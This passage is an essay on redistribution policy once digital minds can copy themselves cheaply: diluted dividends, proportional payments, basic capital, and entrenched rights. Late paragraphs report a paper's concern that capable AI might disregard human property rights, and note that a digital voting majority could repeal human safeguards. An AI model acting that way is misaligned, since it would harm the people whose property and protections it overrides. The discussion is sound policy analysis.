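The same problem arises with any equal payment. Shulman and Bostrom consider a tax-funded basic income for people who have lost their jobs to AI. If digital minds have an equal claim to it and can multiply quickly, the payment has to fall below what a human needs, towards what a digital mind needs.

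Suppose a government has $10,000 a year to pay out for each person. If one digital mind per person also draws an equal stipend, each gets $5,000, just enough for a plain life, and every further copy lowers the amount. An operator gains from making a copy as long as the copy's stipend exceeds its running cost of $17.52 a year. Copying would continue until about 570 recipients shared each $10,000, and the person would receive $17.52 a year, enough to live on for about a day.

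Unequal payments can be worse for people than equal ones. $17.52 buys a digital mind a year of life but a person only 31 hours, so a government that sends each dollar wherever it does the most good would favour digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that governments could avoid this only by favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status and greater need, restricting copying, or combining the two.

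They defend limits on copying with a thought experiment. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would soon step in, perhaps by rationing permits or by making parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Rules we would accept for ourselves in that position may also be fair to digital minds. A charge on copying equal to the dividend works much like the bond.

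Favouring humans is harder to defend. If what a mind is made of doesn't affect its moral status, as Shulman and Bostrom argue, a dividend for humans only discriminates against an emulation, which might remember paying the same taxes in its former body. The objection is weaker for a chatbot character that is not conscious or works very differently from a human. It is strongest when the digital minds are poor, because those that earn only their running costs would have to earn 50% more to cover a tax that funds $9,636 for each human.

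A legislature could try a rule that names neither group and share out the money in proportion to what each recipient needs to live. In this example, that is $5,000 for a person and $17.52 for a digital mind:

| Digital minds for each person | Equal dividend | Dividend for people only | Dividend in proportion to living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $95 | $955 | $926 |
| 1,000 | $9.63 | $9,636 | $2,139 |

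*What one person receives in a year, after paying $876 in tax. Illustrative figures.*

Under the last rule, the person always gets back more than the $876. Each new digital mind adds about half of its running cost to the fund, so the person's payment levels off at about $2,500 no matter how many copies are made. This works because electricity is a far larger share of a digital mind's living costs than of a person's.

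Someone would still have to decide what each being needs. An operator could design digital minds with expensive needs, and an emulation on today's hardware would claim millions of dollars. A utilitarian would object that the $5,000 a person needs could keep 285 digital minds running. Whatever the formula, a majority that gains little from a payment can end it, as the Canadian and Austrian rebates show.

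### Shares given out in advance

Owning part of the energy supply protects people when competition raises energy prices, so a government could give everyone a share in power plants, land or AI companies before digital minds became numerous. Economists call this universal basic capital. Digital minds copied later would get no share, so they would not dilute anyone else's. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* adds that shares keep pace with a growing economy automatically, while a fixed cash payment soon becomes irrelevant unless the government raises it.

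The weakness of tradable shares is that people sell them. A right to 17,520 kilowatt-hours a year is worth $21,900 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone who sold it to get through a hard time could live plainly on the money for a little over four years, and would then have no money or power left. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* therefore argues that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings.

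A ban on sales would prevent an owner who urgently needed an operation from raising money from the share. One compromise would let people sell each year's power but never the share that produces it. The law would also have to stop lenders from taking the income from future years as security, or people could effectively sell the share by borrowing against that income.

Births raise another difficulty. If parents divide their shares among their children, each person's holding shrinks as the population grows. If the government instead issues a new share to every newborn, a digital majority will ask why copies get none, which reopens the argument about dividends.

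Owning a share of the energy supply does not protect people from an energy tax, as the earlier comparison of prices and taxes showed. A majority that cannot buy people's shares can still tax the income from them, which lowers the shares' value just as a land charge lowers the price of a garden.

### Rights that a majority cannot repeal

All these safeguards work only while the laws behind them stay in force. A country could protect them from repeal by an ordinary majority, for example with a constitutional ban on confiscatory taxes like Spain's.

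But a later government can revoke rights that an earlier one called permanent, as Bohn and Stuart warned about carbon permits. Proposed American climate laws stated that emission permits are not property and left future governments free to limit or cancel them.

A government needs to be able to withdraw permits if scientists find that the climate is more fragile than they thought. If permits could not be revoked, it would have to buy them back to respond to new evidence of harm. But a government could also use the power to withdraw permits to target people, and a court would have to tell the two uses apart.

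Entrenchment also depends on who can amend the constitution. Amending the US constitution requires approval from two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a minority can block an amendment if it controls more than a third of either house or more than a quarter of the states. If digital minds had full voting rights and outnumbered people a hundred to one everywhere, people would be about 1 percent of voters in every state, too few to block an amendment. Making copies share their creator's vote would help only while that rule survived.

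*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a more basic way for property rights to fail. People and AI systems might run separate economies and respect each other's property for a while, but on a finite planet they could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals. Sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property rights. The paper's analysis of taxes and dividends assumes that this does not happen.

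Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well, want to keep the arrangement that protects humans, and design their successors to want the same. These voters would not want to repeal the legal safeguards, so the safeguards would not need to be hard to repeal.

The proposal has a moral drawback. Few people object when parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many more would object if parents edited their children's genes to guarantee that respect. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is similarly wrong to engineer digital minds to consent, even if the outcome the minds consent to is fair.

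Even sincere respect for people's property might not stop a digital mind from voting for a uniform charge on energy, because such a charge does not look like taking property. The mind's designers would have to give it some idea of how much a tax can take before it becomes expropriation. That idea would have to survive thousands of years of the mind's own experience while the people it protects live through only a few.
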